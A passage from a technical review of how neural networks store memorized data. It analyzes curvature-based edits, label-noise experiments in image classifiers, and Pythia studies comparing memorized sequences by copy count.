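All of this evidence compares facts that training stored in unknown locations. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) chose where to add new facts to a finished model. Their method is almost the reverse of the curvature edit. They ran Wikipedia text through Llama 3 8B Instruct, computed the K-FAC matrices for one weight matrix in each of five MLP blocks, and trained the model on 3,000 new facts. At every step they removed the part of the gradient that lay in high-curvature directions, which forced the facts into directions that hardly affected the model's predictions on the Wikipedia text.

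On facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, the model gave the new answer 80.5% of the time with question-and-answer prompts, compared with 46.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 73.5 to 76.0, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 50.0. The model also gave the new answer to 69.0% of reworded questions, so flat directions can evidently hold facts that a model can use in more than one wording.

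It is unclear how flat the directions remained. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CurvDelta* that projecting the gradient does not keep the weights within the chosen directions under an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step afterwards. Their method instead projects the complete change to the weights. They used it to teach models mathematics and programming and to remove selected knowledge, both with little damage to other abilities.

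The most informative part of CrispEdit for the dilution argument is a version that adds facts in rounds. After each round, Ikram and colleagues computed the activation and gradient covariances on the facts they had just added and averaged them into the existing ones. This raised the curvature of directions that the new facts used but that had been flat for Wikipedia text, so the next round avoided them. After all 3,000 ZsRE facts had been added, the model answered 71.1% of questions correctly in the question-and-answer format, compared with 3.6% after ordinary fine-tuning in rounds.

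The weights do not change between the end of one round and the start of the next. Only the data used to compute the averages changes, and the same stored fact moves up the spectrum. Its aggregate curvature therefore depends on its weight in the average as well as on how the model stores it, as the definition of the Fisher matrix implies. It is less certain how much updating the averages protects earlier facts. Ordinary fine-tuning uses neither the projection nor the updated averages, so the comparison does not separate their effects. A run that used the projection with the original Wikipedia averages would separate them.

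The shares are also far larger than in pretraining. Ikram and colleagues found that 100 sample texts were enough to preserve the model's general abilities. If every text counts equally, one fact added to such a sample makes up about 1% of the average. In a corpus of a billion sequences, it would take about ten million copies of the fact to reach the same share.

Ordinary pretraining doesn't check the curvature before changing the weights and has no step that keeps new facts out of sharp directions, so CrispEdit cannot show where a fact goes in pretraining. CrispEdit protects a fact that contributes to the average by blocking changes that would damage it. Without that protection, training on other texts can freely change the same weights, and the model recovers the fact only when it trains on another mention.

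## Mislabelled and random images repeated every epoch

An image classifier trains on every image once per epoch, whereas a language model may go thousands of training steps without encountering a rare fact. After 300 epochs, the classifier has trained on each image 300 times, but in a dataset of N images, each still makes up only 1/N of the data. Experiments on images therefore show the effect of repeating an example many times while its share of the data stays tiny. They also make memorization easy to identify, because researchers can give some images labels unrelated to their content, and the network can learn those labels only by memorizing them.

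### A vision transformer trained on false labels

Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave 10% of the images random labels and trained for 300 epochs. They then applied the curvature edit to the MLP blocks in the first and last of the model's twelve layers, keeping 75% of the curvature mass.

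| | Mislabelled images given their false label | Mislabelled images given their true label | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Truncated singular values | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

The edited network classifies the mislabelled images about as accurately as images it was not trained on. Leaving aside the 3.5% that still get their false label, it gives the true label for 69% of them, close to its 71.7% accuracy on validation images. Training on the false labels evidently did not destroy the network's ability to recognize these images.

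Ketha and Ramaswamy found that networks trained on shuffled labels can retain information about the true labels in their inner layers (cited in Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026, *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*). Baygorrea and Gomes themselves replaced every label in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a wrong one. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network must have recognized the digits well enough to avoid the right answer.

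The size of the gain in validation accuracy is less certain. Merullo and colleagues give the unedited network's accuracy as 67.0% in their results but 68.7% in their description of the training. The higher figure would reduce the gain from 4.7 points to 3.0. The same architecture reached 77.2% when trained without false labels, so the edit recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

Truncating singular values reduced recall of the false labels just as much, but it recovered fewer true labels and barely improved validation accuracy. This result supports the curvature ranking more strongly than the language-model test did, because the two edits performed about equally well there. However, the curvature estimate for the first layer is crude. The network splits each image into 196 patches and adds a class token, from which it predicts the label. Merullo and colleagues collected activations and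 gradients only at the class token, although the first layer's MLP processes all 197 positions.

### Three hundred exposures and an unchanged share

If the dilution argument is right, the memorized images will stay in flat directions. As with text, extra epochs can strengthen the memory of an image, but they don't change the image's share of the Fisher matrix, which is one in 1.28 million here.

The result refutes the looser claim that repetition alone moves memorized data into high-curvature directions. If a few hundred exposures were enough, most of the false labels should have survived the edit. Repeating an item more often than the rest of the data might still move it into those directions, but no image here was repeated more often than the others.

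The experiment doesn't show that extra exposures leave curvature unchanged. The edit keeps a fixed fraction of the curvature mass, so it would remove the same components even if longer training had doubled the curvature of every direction. To detect such a change, one would have to measure the curvature along the same images' directions after, say, 30 and 300 epochs.

The curvature sample is also small, at 10,000 training images. If Merullo and colleagues chose them at random, the sample included about 1,000 of the roughly 128,000 mislabelled images in the training set. Like the quotations missing from the language-model sample, the other 127,000 did not contribute to the average.

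This makes it possible to test the effect of share without training another network. The network saw every mislabelled image 300 times, but only those in the sample count towards the average, each making up one part in 10,000. If a larger share protects a memory from the edit, the mislabelled images in the sample should keep their false labels more often than those outside it. Inclusion in the sample cannot explain most of the surviving false labels, though. If the 3.5% survival rate holds for all the mislabelled images, about 4,500 false labels survived, over four times the number of mislabelled images in the sample.

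### Stronger weight decay, wider separation

Merullo and colleagues also trained versions of the network with weight decay from 0.05 to 0.6 and compared how strongly memorized and clean images activated different parts of the spectrum. In the main model, which used 0.3, clean images activated the top tenth of the eigenvectors in the last layer more than twice as strongly as memorized images did. This separation tended to grow with weight decay and made a large jump at around 0.3. The trend was weaker for bands of singular vectors.

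The one-weight model from the discussion of copy counts does not predict this. In that model, a tenfold increase in weight decay raises the aggregate curvature of a single-copy text from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which should bring memorized items slightly closer to the shared directions. But the model has only one direction to use, whereas a real network can redistribute what it learns among many.

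Weight decay may lead the network to process ordinary images with fewer directions, which would leave more of the spectrum for memorized ones. Merullo and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank of weight matrices, roughly the number of directions a matrix substantially uses. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a network's inner layers have low rank when it learns true labels and much higher rank when it learns random labels. General patterns therefore seem to need fewer directions than a list of exceptions.

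Weight decay can also reduce how much a network memorizes. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests a penalty that favours low-rank weights. With 60% false labels on MNIST, this penalty outperformed ordinary weight decay by nearly 18 percentage points, and the network memorized fewer of the false labels. Merullo and colleagues report only activation ratios for their different settings, so some of the wider separation could come from networks that had memorized less. Measuring each network's recall of the false labels and then editing it would show whether stronger weight decay makes memorized images easier to remove.

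### Noise images in a small network

Bernstein and colleagues used a much smaller network and avoided both K-FAC and the small sample. They trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images plus 500 images of random Gaussian noise. Each noise image matched the mean and variance of a randomly chosen class, but its label came from a separate random draw. The 500 noise images were all different and made up about 1% of the data. After 200 epochs, the network classified every training image as labelled.

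The researchers then computed the exact Fisher matrix of each layer over CIFAR-10 and the noise images together. They treated a layer's weights as one vector and projected it onto the k eigenvectors with the highest curvature, leaving the other layers' weights unchanged. After each projection, they re-estimated the batch normalization statistics, the averages the network uses to rescale its activations, and measured accuracy.

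In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on both training and test images from CIFAR-10. With the same 45, the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their assigned labels. Guessing would match about 10% of the labels, so the projection removed much of the memorization but not all of it.

Each noise image was one of 50,500 images in the average, the same share as a text with about 20,000 copies in a corpus of a billion sequences. Even with that share, the noise images were not among the sharpest directions. The comparison with text is loose, because nearly every CIFAR-10 image uses the first layer's basic visual features, whereas many shared directions in a language model are used by only some of the text.

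The noise images can't all have had their own directions in this layer. In its standard form, the first layer of ResNet-20 has 432 weights, so it has at most 432 perpendicular directions, fewer than the number of noise images. Bernstein and colleagues measured what fraction of the images contributes to each eigenvector. Noise images contributed mainly to the bottom of the spectrum, but the fraction fell only about tenfold from top to bottom. If only one image contributed to an eigenvector, the fraction would be 1/50,500.

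A deletion experiment supports the same conclusion. Bernstein and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix of a single image and removed its top eigenvectors from the weights. With ten classes, such a matrix has at most nine eigenvectors with nonzero curvature. Removing nine eigenvectors computed from one noise image reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The noise images evidently share directions that matter little for real photographs.

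### A large group of unique images

A group of images can therefore have a large share even if each image in it is unique. As with near-duplicates, if the gradients of m memorized images have a pairwise cosine of r, the curvature along their common direction is 1 + (m − 1)r times that of a single image. With r = 0.1, this factor is about 51 for 500 noise images and about 5,000 for 50,000 real images, so the noise images still rank far lower. But if the group of noise images grew, its common direction would move up the spectrum even if no image occurred twice.

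Bernstein and colleagues did not vary the number of noise images, but a second experiment involved a larger group of images. They changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels to wrong ones and trained the network to fit them all. Using the same weights, they then computed the Fisher matrix twice, once from only the correctly labelled images and once from a sample of the full training set.

In a late convolutional layer, the matrix from correctly labelled images separated the two groups. As the researchers kept more eigenvectors, accuracy on the clean images peaked before recall of the false labels did, and the network recovered some of the true labels. The separation was weaker with the full sample and broke down when they projected all the layers at once. A tenth of the data was enough to mix the memorized labels into the top of the spectrum.

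This would be hard to explain if each mislabelled image had its own direction. One image would add only 1/50,000 to the average along its direction, so leaving out the mislabelled images would hardly change the ranking. They must therefore affect the sharp directions collectively. They may also contribute disproportionately. If the network is less certain of false labels and each mislabelled image has five times the curvature of a clean one, a tenth of the images supplies over a third of the total curvature.

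Unlike the noise images, the mislabelled images don't depend on a small common set of directions. Removing nine eigenvectors for one mislabelled image left recall of the others' false labels at 99.8%. In the first layer, the ratio of the mislabelled images' contribution to that of the clean images was constant across the whole spectrum. A photograph of a cat has the same edges and colours whatever its label, and the Fisher matrix uses labels sampled from the network's predictions instead of the training labels.

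The vision transformer's edit worked even though its curvature sample presumably included mislabelled images too. K-FAC may have helped because, for directions that only the mislabelled images use, it roughly squares their 10% share, making these directions look about ten times flatter than they are. The networks and the edited layers also differ, so measuring K-FAC's effect would require comparing it with the exact matrix on the same network.

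Memorized content that applies to a large share of the training data can still rank below something more general. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt, using a fixed set of M rules. The network first learned to handle new rules, then memorized the set and became worse at new ones. Projecting the second block's MLP onto its top directions recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules but reduced performance on the memorized ones. The same projection elsewhere in the network only reduced performance. Each memorized rule applied to 1/M of the prompts, while a general method for inferring rules could apply to all of them.

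A linear model in the same paper shows that memorizing directions can also be flat without dilution, only relative to informative features that vary more strongly. Each example has informative features and a "barcode", a set of random numbers unrelated to its label, which the model uses to fit the false labels. Every example has a barcode, so averaging over examples doesn't dilute the memorizing directions.

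With n training examples, r informative features and d barcode features, deleting the barcode weights reduces the squared error on new examples by d/(n − r − d − 1) times the variance of the label noise. For n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 100, the reduction is 11% of the noise variance. A similar effect may explain why the vision transformer became more accurate on validation images. But if an informative feature varies too little, its direction mixes with those of the barcodes, and removing the flat directions also removes useful information.

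### The last layer

In the last layer of the network trained with noise images, the projection did not separate the memorized images at all. As Bernstein and colleagues kept more eigenvectors, accuracy on the noise images rose together with accuracy on CIFAR-10 training and test images. About the top 5% of directions contained nearly all the information needed for the predictions. The noise images therefore depended on the same sharp directions as the real photographs.

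*Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) describes neural collapse, which could explain this. Late in training, the activations just before the last layer become nearly identical for all training images with the same label. The paper cites earlier work that found the same with completely random labels. If this happened here, a noise image labelled "cat" would reach the last layer with almost the same activations as a real cat. Its term in that layer's Fisher matrix would point in the same direction as those of the 5,000 real cats, so there would be no separate direction for an edit to remove.

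The network would then have to memorize in earlier layers, by moving each noise image's activations towards those of its assigned class. In experiments that fit this account, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on pairs of classes with 2.5% to 40% label noise and found that the more the networks memorized, the more widely the activations of unseen test images scattered before the last layer. This suggests that memorizing false labels also disturbs how the earlier layers arrange other images.

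Memorized labels may be easier to separate in the last layer while the network is still learning them. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, tracked the effective rank of last-layer gradients in several image classifiers. The rank rose as the networks memorized false labels, because the mislabelled images added gradients in weak or unused directions, and fell once the networks had fitted those images. Bernstein and colleagues measured only the end of training, after the networks had fitted every label, so the two results are compatible.

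The peak effective rank of the gradients in a ResNet18 rose from 28.9 without label noise to 62.7 with 20% false labels and 97.1 with 60%. Tripling the number of mislabelled images only doubled the increase over the clean network, so these images probably shared many of the added directions. However, Bathula and Joshi computed gradients using the labels used in training and subtracted the mean gradient, so they measured how the gradients spread out rather than the aggregate curvature defined by the Fisher matrix.

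The last-layer result rules out any general claim that memorized data lies in flat directions. The vision transformer result is consistent with this, because the last layer edited in that model was an MLP block before the final classifier. A network may use flat directions in one layer to associate an image with its label and sharp directions in another to produce the answer.

If repeated text that survives a curvature edit depends on sharp directions in some layer, repetition is not necessarily the cause. The noise images relied on shared directions in the last layer, although each occurred only once in the dataset. To show that repetition is the cause, one would have to compare, within the same layer, texts with many copies and texts with few.

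## Often-repeated and rarely seen sequences in Pythia

Pythia's developers released its training data and many intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can count the copies of a memorized sequence and track how a model learned it. Hedderich and colleagues used Pythia to compare memorized sequences that have more than five copies with those that have five or fewer. They measured gradients rather than curvature, but theirs appears to be the closest published comparison by copy count.

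### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

The grouping comes from Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. They count a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces exactly the next 32. Recited sequences are memorized sequences with at least six copies, mostly web boilerplate, religious texts and software licences. Reconstructed sequences follow a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or increasing numbers, which a model can continue without having stored the text. Recollected sequences are the remaining memorized sequences. Many of these are also legal or religious texts, and Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model has learned the small differences between versions, such as two translations of a verse.

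The choice of six copies is based on perplexity in the 12-billion-parameter model. Among sequences with few copies, memorized ones have a different perplexity distribution from the rest. The difference is largest at six copies and almost disappears for highly duplicated text.

Six copies are still a tiny share of Pythia's training data, which was about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 146 million sequences of 2,048 tokens. If a text with six copies is a hundred times sharper along its own direction than other texts are along a shared one, then by the simple crossover formula its direction has higher curvature only when fewer than 600 sequences use the shared direction. A widely copied licence could have higher curvature than directions that far more sequences use, so the recited group probably covers a large range of the curvature spectrum.

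Recited sequences make up most of the memorized text at every model size, but recollected ones grow fastest, from 4.49% of the total in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the largest. In Prashanth and colleagues' regression models, extra copies make memorization more likely for sequences with at most five copies but have little effect on sequences with more. If that is right, extra copies could keep raising a text's share of the Fisher matrix long past the point where they help the model memorize it.

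### Three factors in a change of loss

Hedderich and colleagues ask how one training step changes the loss on a particular sequence x. The step is a sum of parts: one for each sequence in the training batch, one for momentum (the optimizer's running average of earlier gradients) and one for weight decay. If a part subtracts the vector u from the weights, it changes the loss on x by

−Φ · u = −‖Φ‖ ‖u‖ cos(Φ, u)

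Here Φ is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. This averaging makes the parts add up exactly to the total change in loss.

The length ‖Φ‖ measures how sensitive the loss on x is to changes in the weights, and ‖u‖ is the size of the update. The cosine measures how closely Φ and u align. The part lowers the loss on x when the cosine is positive and raises it when the cosine is negative. Hedderich and colleagues describe a sequence with small Φ as having a flat loss landscape, but "flat" here refers to the slope of the loss, not its curvature.

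The researchers applied the method to Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 128 sequences of 64 tokens for each model. The sequences form four groups of 32, two memorized and two unmemorized. An appendix lists both control groups as having at most five copies, which is probably a misprint. They filtered out code, repetitive text and sequences with many digits, so most of the examples resemble ordinary prose.

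The researchers simulated the updates. At each checkpoint, they took 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data, added the test sequences and calculated the step that AdamW would take. The optimizer's internal state is not public, so they left out momentum and estimated the typical size of each weight's gradient from another 256 sequences.

The table gives the results for the 1-billion-parameter model through most of training.

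| Group | Copies | Memorized | Alignment with its own update | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than 5 | Yes | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256 |
| Recollected | At most 5 | Yes | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Duplicated control | More than 5 | No | About 0.18 | Near zero |
| Control | At most 5 | No | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Recited sequences also had the highest sensitivity and the smallest updates. Until step 128, training on other text improved the model's predictions of them. After step 256, it worsened those predictions, and increasingly so until the end of training. According to Hedderich and colleagues, this forgetting makes extra copies necessary. They conclude that a recollected sequence occupies a part of the weight space that training on other text does not change.

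The groups match on which side of the five-copy limit they fall, but not on the exact number of copies. Recited sequences may well have far more copies than the duplicated controls, so it is unclear whether the conflict begins at a particular number of copies.

### From gradients to curvature

Any conclusion about curvature from these measurements is an inference. Let d be the unit vector along the gradient of a memorized sequence, and let g be the gradient of another training text. Alignment with the other training data depends on the average of d · g, whereas aggregate curvature along d depends on the average of (d · g)² (strictly, with g computed on tokens drawn from the model's predictions instead of the actual tokens).

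An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so if other texts push against a recited sequence on average, the curvature they contribute along d cannot be zero. This conflict fits the prediction that much-repeated text has higher aggregate curvature, and it is hard to reconcile with a pure own direction.

Near-zero alignment is harder to interpret because it fits both a rare sequence stored in a flat direction, as the dilution argument predicts, and a sharp direction in which the other texts' gradients cancel. For example, if d · g is +1 for 500 texts and −1 for another 500, the average is zero and the curvature is 1. If d · g is instead −0.1 for all 1,000 texts, the average is −0.1 but the curvature is only 0.01, so the first direction is a hundred times sharper despite having no net conflict.

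The control sequences show that this matters in practice. The model has not memorized them, so it must predict them largely with its general abilities, yet their alignment with other training data is also near zero. Near-zero alignment for recollected sequences is therefore weak evidence that they have directions of their own. A better test would take the product of d with each training sequence's gradient separately, square each product, and then average the squares. This would need little more than the gradients that Hedderich and colleagues already compute.

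The conflict is also evidence against one version of shared storage, in which the model recites a licence using mechanisms that serve general text. If that were so, further training on general text should maintain those mechanisms and the model's ability to recite the licence. Instead, recited sequences seem to use the same weights as other texts but pull them in the opposite direction. This resembles the one-weight model, with other texts in place of weight decay.

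Repetition alone should produce some conflict, because a text with more copies can stay memorized despite a stronger opposing pull. Along a weight direction that no other text uses, only weight decay would supply that pull. Hedderich and colleagues found that both weight decay and other training data opposed recited sequences more strongly than recollected ones.

### High sensitivity and small updates

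High sensitivity together with small updates gives another hint about curvature. With plain gradient descent, a small update from a sequence would point along that sequence's gradient, so the alignment would be almost 1 for every group. The actual values are much lower because AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size.

In a model with two weights whose gradients typically have sizes 10 and 0.1, a sequence with gradient (1, 0.1) produces an update proportional to (0.1, 1), which has length 1.00 and a cosine of 0.20 with the gradient. If the gradient is (1, 0.03) instead, its length hardly changes, but the update becomes (0.1, 0.3), which has length 0.32 and a cosine of 0.34 with the gradient. A gradient concentrated on weights that usually have large gradients thus produces a smaller update that is more closely aligned with the gradient, as seen in the recited sequences.

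The typical gradient size in AdamW is the square root of an average squared gradient. These averages are the diagonal entries of the empirical Fisher matrix, apart from the averaging over batches. The measurements therefore suggest that recited sequences depend on weights with high aggregate curvature. The 256 sequences used for the estimate probably included few or none of the recited ones, so most of that curvature must come from other texts.

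Differences in token rarity could also explain this pattern. Each token has its own input embedding, a vector of weights that receives a gradient only when the token occurs. The embeddings of rare tokens therefore have small typical gradients, so AdamW enlarges their updates. If recited sequences contain fewer rare tokens, they would show the same pattern however the model stores them. This could explain a good part of the difference, because input embeddings were the main source of alignment for the control groups. Repeating the comparison with only the MLP weights would help test this explanation. Even then, a direction that combines many individually sharp weights can be flat, so the diagonal cannot replace a measurement of curvature along the sequence's gradient.

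### Layers and model size

In the 1-billion-parameter model, memorized sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where their alignment with their own updates was also highest. The MLP blocks contributed most to this alignment, about twice as much as they did for the controls. Opposition from other texts and from weight decay was concentrated in layers 0 to 3.

Merullo and colleagues applied the curvature edit to much higher layers, 23 to 25 of the 32 in OLMo 2 7B. The two results are compatible if a model begins to retrieve a text in its lower layers and selects the exact words in its upper layers. Recitation might then rely on sharp directions near the input and flat directions near the output, so removing either would stop it.

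*Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) found some support for this division. They trained small image-recognition networks on Pythia's attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Low layers were the most informative for memorized text whose continuation was largely predictable from the prompt, with a peak at layer 6 in the largest model. For other memorized text, the most informative were the final layers, particularly their attention to the few tokens just before the one being predicted.

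Weight decay worked against recited sequences less as models grew, and in the largest models it slightly helped memorized sequences on average. A larger model may have more room to keep repeated text separate from other text. If so, repetition should lead to less overlap in larger models, although it would still raise a text's share of the average. The famous quotations in OLMo 2 loosely fit this explanation, since more of them survived the curvature edit in the 1B model than in the 7B model.

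### Deleting weights and attention heads

Hedderich and colleagues tested whether their method finds weights the model needs for recitation by setting the most influential weights to zero. They ranked the weights, excluding embeddings, by how much each had helped lower the loss on the 64 memorized sequences when the model trained on them. With a ranking based only on checkpoints up to step 2,000, zeroing one weight in 5,000 almost eliminated exact recitation in the final 1B model. When they summed influence over more of training, zeroing one in 50,000 was enough. The smaller deletions raised the loss on the control sequences by less than 0.1, a perplexity increase of at most about 10%.

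One weight in 50,000 is at most about 20,000 weights, or about 300 for each of the 64 memorized sequences. Each sequence could depend on its own small set of these weights, or all of them could depend on the same set. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because the researchers tested the deletion on the same sequences they used to choose the weights. Testing it on other memorized sequences would show which is true. The model should still recite them if the sets are separate, and fail to if all memorized sequences depend on the same weights.

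A second experiment suggests that recited and recollected sequences rely on some of the same machinery. The updates from recited sequences aligned with one another throughout training, and until about step 20,000 this alignment came mainly from attention in the lower layers. The researchers therefore zeroed the attention heads in those layers, which move information between tokens, one at a time. Zeroing most heads had little effect, but without head 0 of layer 0, the 1B model reproduced only 5 of the recited sequences and 1 of the recollected ones.

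This suggests a third possibility besides storing a text in its own direction or in general mechanisms. The model may have machinery for recitation that many memorized texts share. Such machinery can have high aggregate curvature even if each text is rare. By the formula for near-duplicates, if the gradients of 10,000 memorized texts had a pairwise cosine of 0.1 in these weights, their common direction would have about 1,000 times the curvature of one text's own direction.

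Zeroing the head also raised the loss on the control sequences by about 0.25, or 28% in perplexity, so the model uses it for ordinary text too. The head mattered at least as much for recollected sequences as for recited ones, which gives no sign that repetition makes the model rely on it more. The head may supply information about the preceding tokens that the model needs before it can look up any text. In that case, zeroing it blocks access to memorized text that may be stored elsewhere in the model.

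*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) had already linked memorization to one attention head near the input in a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters. Dentan and colleagues attribute that result partly to the examples, 54% of which were code, whose syntax makes many tokens easy to guess. This objection applies less to Hedderich and colleagues, who filtered out code. But they found no single head with a comparable effect in the Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

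### How rare the recollected sequences are

The comparison by copy count assumes that recollected sequences are rare. Huang and colleagues examined memorized sequences with very low copy counts in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and concluded that the counts were misleading. Of these sequences, 54% followed templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other texts, with different spacing, punctuation or wording. Another 17% continued a pattern such as an ordered series of numbers, and 8% combined several common patterns. In some cases, a checkpoint from before the sequence first occurred in training could already produce it.

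The training curves reported by Hedderich and colleagues support the same conclusion. The loss on recollected sequences had separated from the loss on the controls by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. If copies occur at random times, a sequence with five copies has less than a 4% chance of having appeared by then. The model must therefore have predicted most of these sequences better than the controls before it was trained on them. For recited sequences, the losses separated at step 256, when even a sequence with 100 copies has only about a one in six chance of having appeared.

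This changes how to interpret the near-zero alignment. A recollected sequence may be a variant of a template that occurs thousands of times, so the model can reproduce it mostly through the template's common direction. That direction would have high aggregate curvature, but the variants' gradients could still roughly cancel. The sequences that seem to be rare text represented in flat directions might then be largely common text represented in sharp ones. Grouping sequences by their number of near-duplicates as well as exact copies would reduce this problem.

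Dentan and colleagues go further and argue that duplication doesn't produce a distinct kind of memorization. When they trained networks to recognize Prashanth and colleagues' categories from attention weights, the recollected class had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 64.7%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four classes. They then replaced the categories with three others: unmemorized text, text the model can guess from the prompt, and all other memorized text. The lowest F1 score for any of these classes was 89.0%. Their two best classifications didn't use copy counts.

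Their result covers attention weights but not the MLP blocks, where Hedderich and colleagues found the largest contribution to memorization. The dilution argument would also predict this result, because averaging does not change how the model recites a text.

### Memories that return without another encounter

If a text has its own direction, later training on other text should leave that direction largely intact. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tested whether models retain text they have seen only once. They used two open models, Pythia 1B and Amber-7B, and selected early training sequences that were hard to compress, meaning that they stayed above 80% of their original length. At a series of later checkpoints, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of each sequence and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the true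 next 64.

Most sequences were never memorized. For the others, the edit distance fluctuated between checkpoints with no overall trend, and some sequences that seemed forgotten reappeared without another exposure. The variance stayed constant, whereas in a random walk it would grow over time, and a statistical test rejected a random walk for both models.

The researchers then looked at sequences for which the model's continuation was more than 50 edits from the original at step 10,000 but came within 10 edits during the next 10,000 steps. They added a small amount of Gaussian noise to every weight of the step-10,000 checkpoint and generated a continuation, repeating this 200 times for each sequence and keeping the best result. The noise recovered many of these "latent" sequences, with edit distances similar to those at step 19,000. It did not recover sequences that the model had seen but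 never memorized, or had not yet seen. The researchers also sampled 200 continuations from the unchanged model at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the choice of tokens is), but this did not reliably recover the latent sequences either.

Random noise cannot supply the missing words, so the model must already have been close to producing them. Consistent with this, latent sequences had a much lower loss than unmemorized ones. Typically, the correct token at some position may rank just behind another, and choosing the wrong one makes the rest of the continuation go wrong too. If each perturbation has a 2% chance of correcting the mistake, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of 200 perturbations will do so.

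The noise experiment provides little evidence about whether the memory is in flat directions. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each weight in a model with a billion weights moves the weights a total distance of about 63, but only about 0.002 along any one direction. If a memory uses a few directions, the noise would barely move the weights along them, whether those directions were flat or sharp.

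The fluctuations over training are more informative. If no other text affected a direction, nothing would restore weights that drifted along it, and small disturbances should accumulate. Duan and colleagues suggest that the memory is a stable point to which training returns the weights. That would require the loss on some later data to rise when the weights move away from the point, so the direction would have positive aggregate curvature. Alternatively, the memory may stay fixed in a flat direction while the shared weights needed to recite it fluctuate. Other texts would keep those fluctuations within bounds, and recitation quality would vary without a trend.

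Near-duplicates could also renew the model's memory of a sequence. Duan and colleagues used deduplicated data and repeated the analysis without sequences that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another training example. A template that changes one word in every 25 would pass this filter. The two sequences they print are a website's disclaimer about product claims and an automated reply from an Ubuntu chat channel. Both probably have many variants. At all three checkpoints shown, the model reproduces most of the disclaimer's general wording but not the closing sentence about the particular website.

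One could test the role of flat directions by adding noise only to the weight components with low K-FAC curvature, and then adding noise of the same size only to those with high curvature. If a latent sequence is stored in flat directions while the rest of the model fluctuates around it, noise in the high-curvature components should recover the sequence more often than noise in the low-curvature ones.

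## Documents planted in training at known copy counts

The Pythia studies compare texts that happened to be common or rare on the web, and common texts differ from rare ones in more than their number of copies. A common text such as a software licence is also formulaic, has many near-duplicates and contains few rare words. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the texts themselves and planting each one in the training data a set number of times. The experiments in this section show how memorization depends on the number of copies, and some give evidence on whether a repeated text shares weights with general abilities, but none measured curvature.

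### Repeated stories and random strings

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a language model with 344 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. They repeated each of 100 stories 128 times and mixed them with 20,000 stories that appeared once. Each repeated story made up about one training sequence in 256, the same share as about four million copies in a corpus of a billion sequences. Few experiments give single texts such a large share. By the simple crossover formula, a story that is a hundred times sharper along its own direction would match the curvature of a shared direction that 39% of all sequences use. The real curvature must be lower, because the model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero and confident predictions flatten the loss.

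For comparison, the researchers built a second dataset by attaching strings of random tokens to 100 stories and repeating each altered story 128 times. They then tried to remove the memorized text from both models with two existing methods. One trains a mask that prunes neurons, and the other, integrated gradients, scores each neuron by its contribution to the model's predictions. Both methods then switch off the highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

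Switching off these neurons raised the loss on the memorized text in both models, but it harmed general performance more in the model that had memorized ordinary stories. Integrated gradients was very effective at removing the random strings but much less effective at removing the stories. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that natural text becomes entangled with general language ability, meaning the same components support both.

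Part of the contrast may come from measuring forgetting as the rise in loss on the memorized text. A model that forgets a story can still predict much of it from its knowledge of English, so the loss rises only to the level of any other story. A model that forgets a random string has no such knowledge to use, so if the tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, the loss can rise to nearly 11 nats per token. This difference doesn't explain the greater damage to general performance, so the case for entanglement doesn't depend on how forgetting was measured.

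The stories and the random strings had the same number of copies, so the difference between them can come from the kind of text but not from repetition. Stories have similar gradients, as near-duplicates do, while a random string has little in common with any other text. The experiment is therefore evidence that natural text shares storage, but it cannot show whether sharing increases with the number of copies.

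Ghosal and colleagues also give a theorem for a two-layer linear network trained with squared loss. The network can store the repeated example in general features or in features that only this example has. Training of this kind converges to the smallest weights that fit the data, and they argue that storing the example across the general features takes smaller weights than storing it in its own.

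This argument does not depend on the number of copies. Once the network fits an example exactly, a second copy adds no constraint, so the solution is the same for one copy as for 128. The proof also assumes that the network can change its general features and still fit all the other examples. In a linear network, the smallest change that fits one more example without disturbing the rest uses only the part of that example's features that the other examples do not span. If they span all of its general features, the network stores the text only in the example's unique features, which is the opposite outcome. The experiments are better evidence for entanglement than the theorem.

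### Neurons reserved for repeated text

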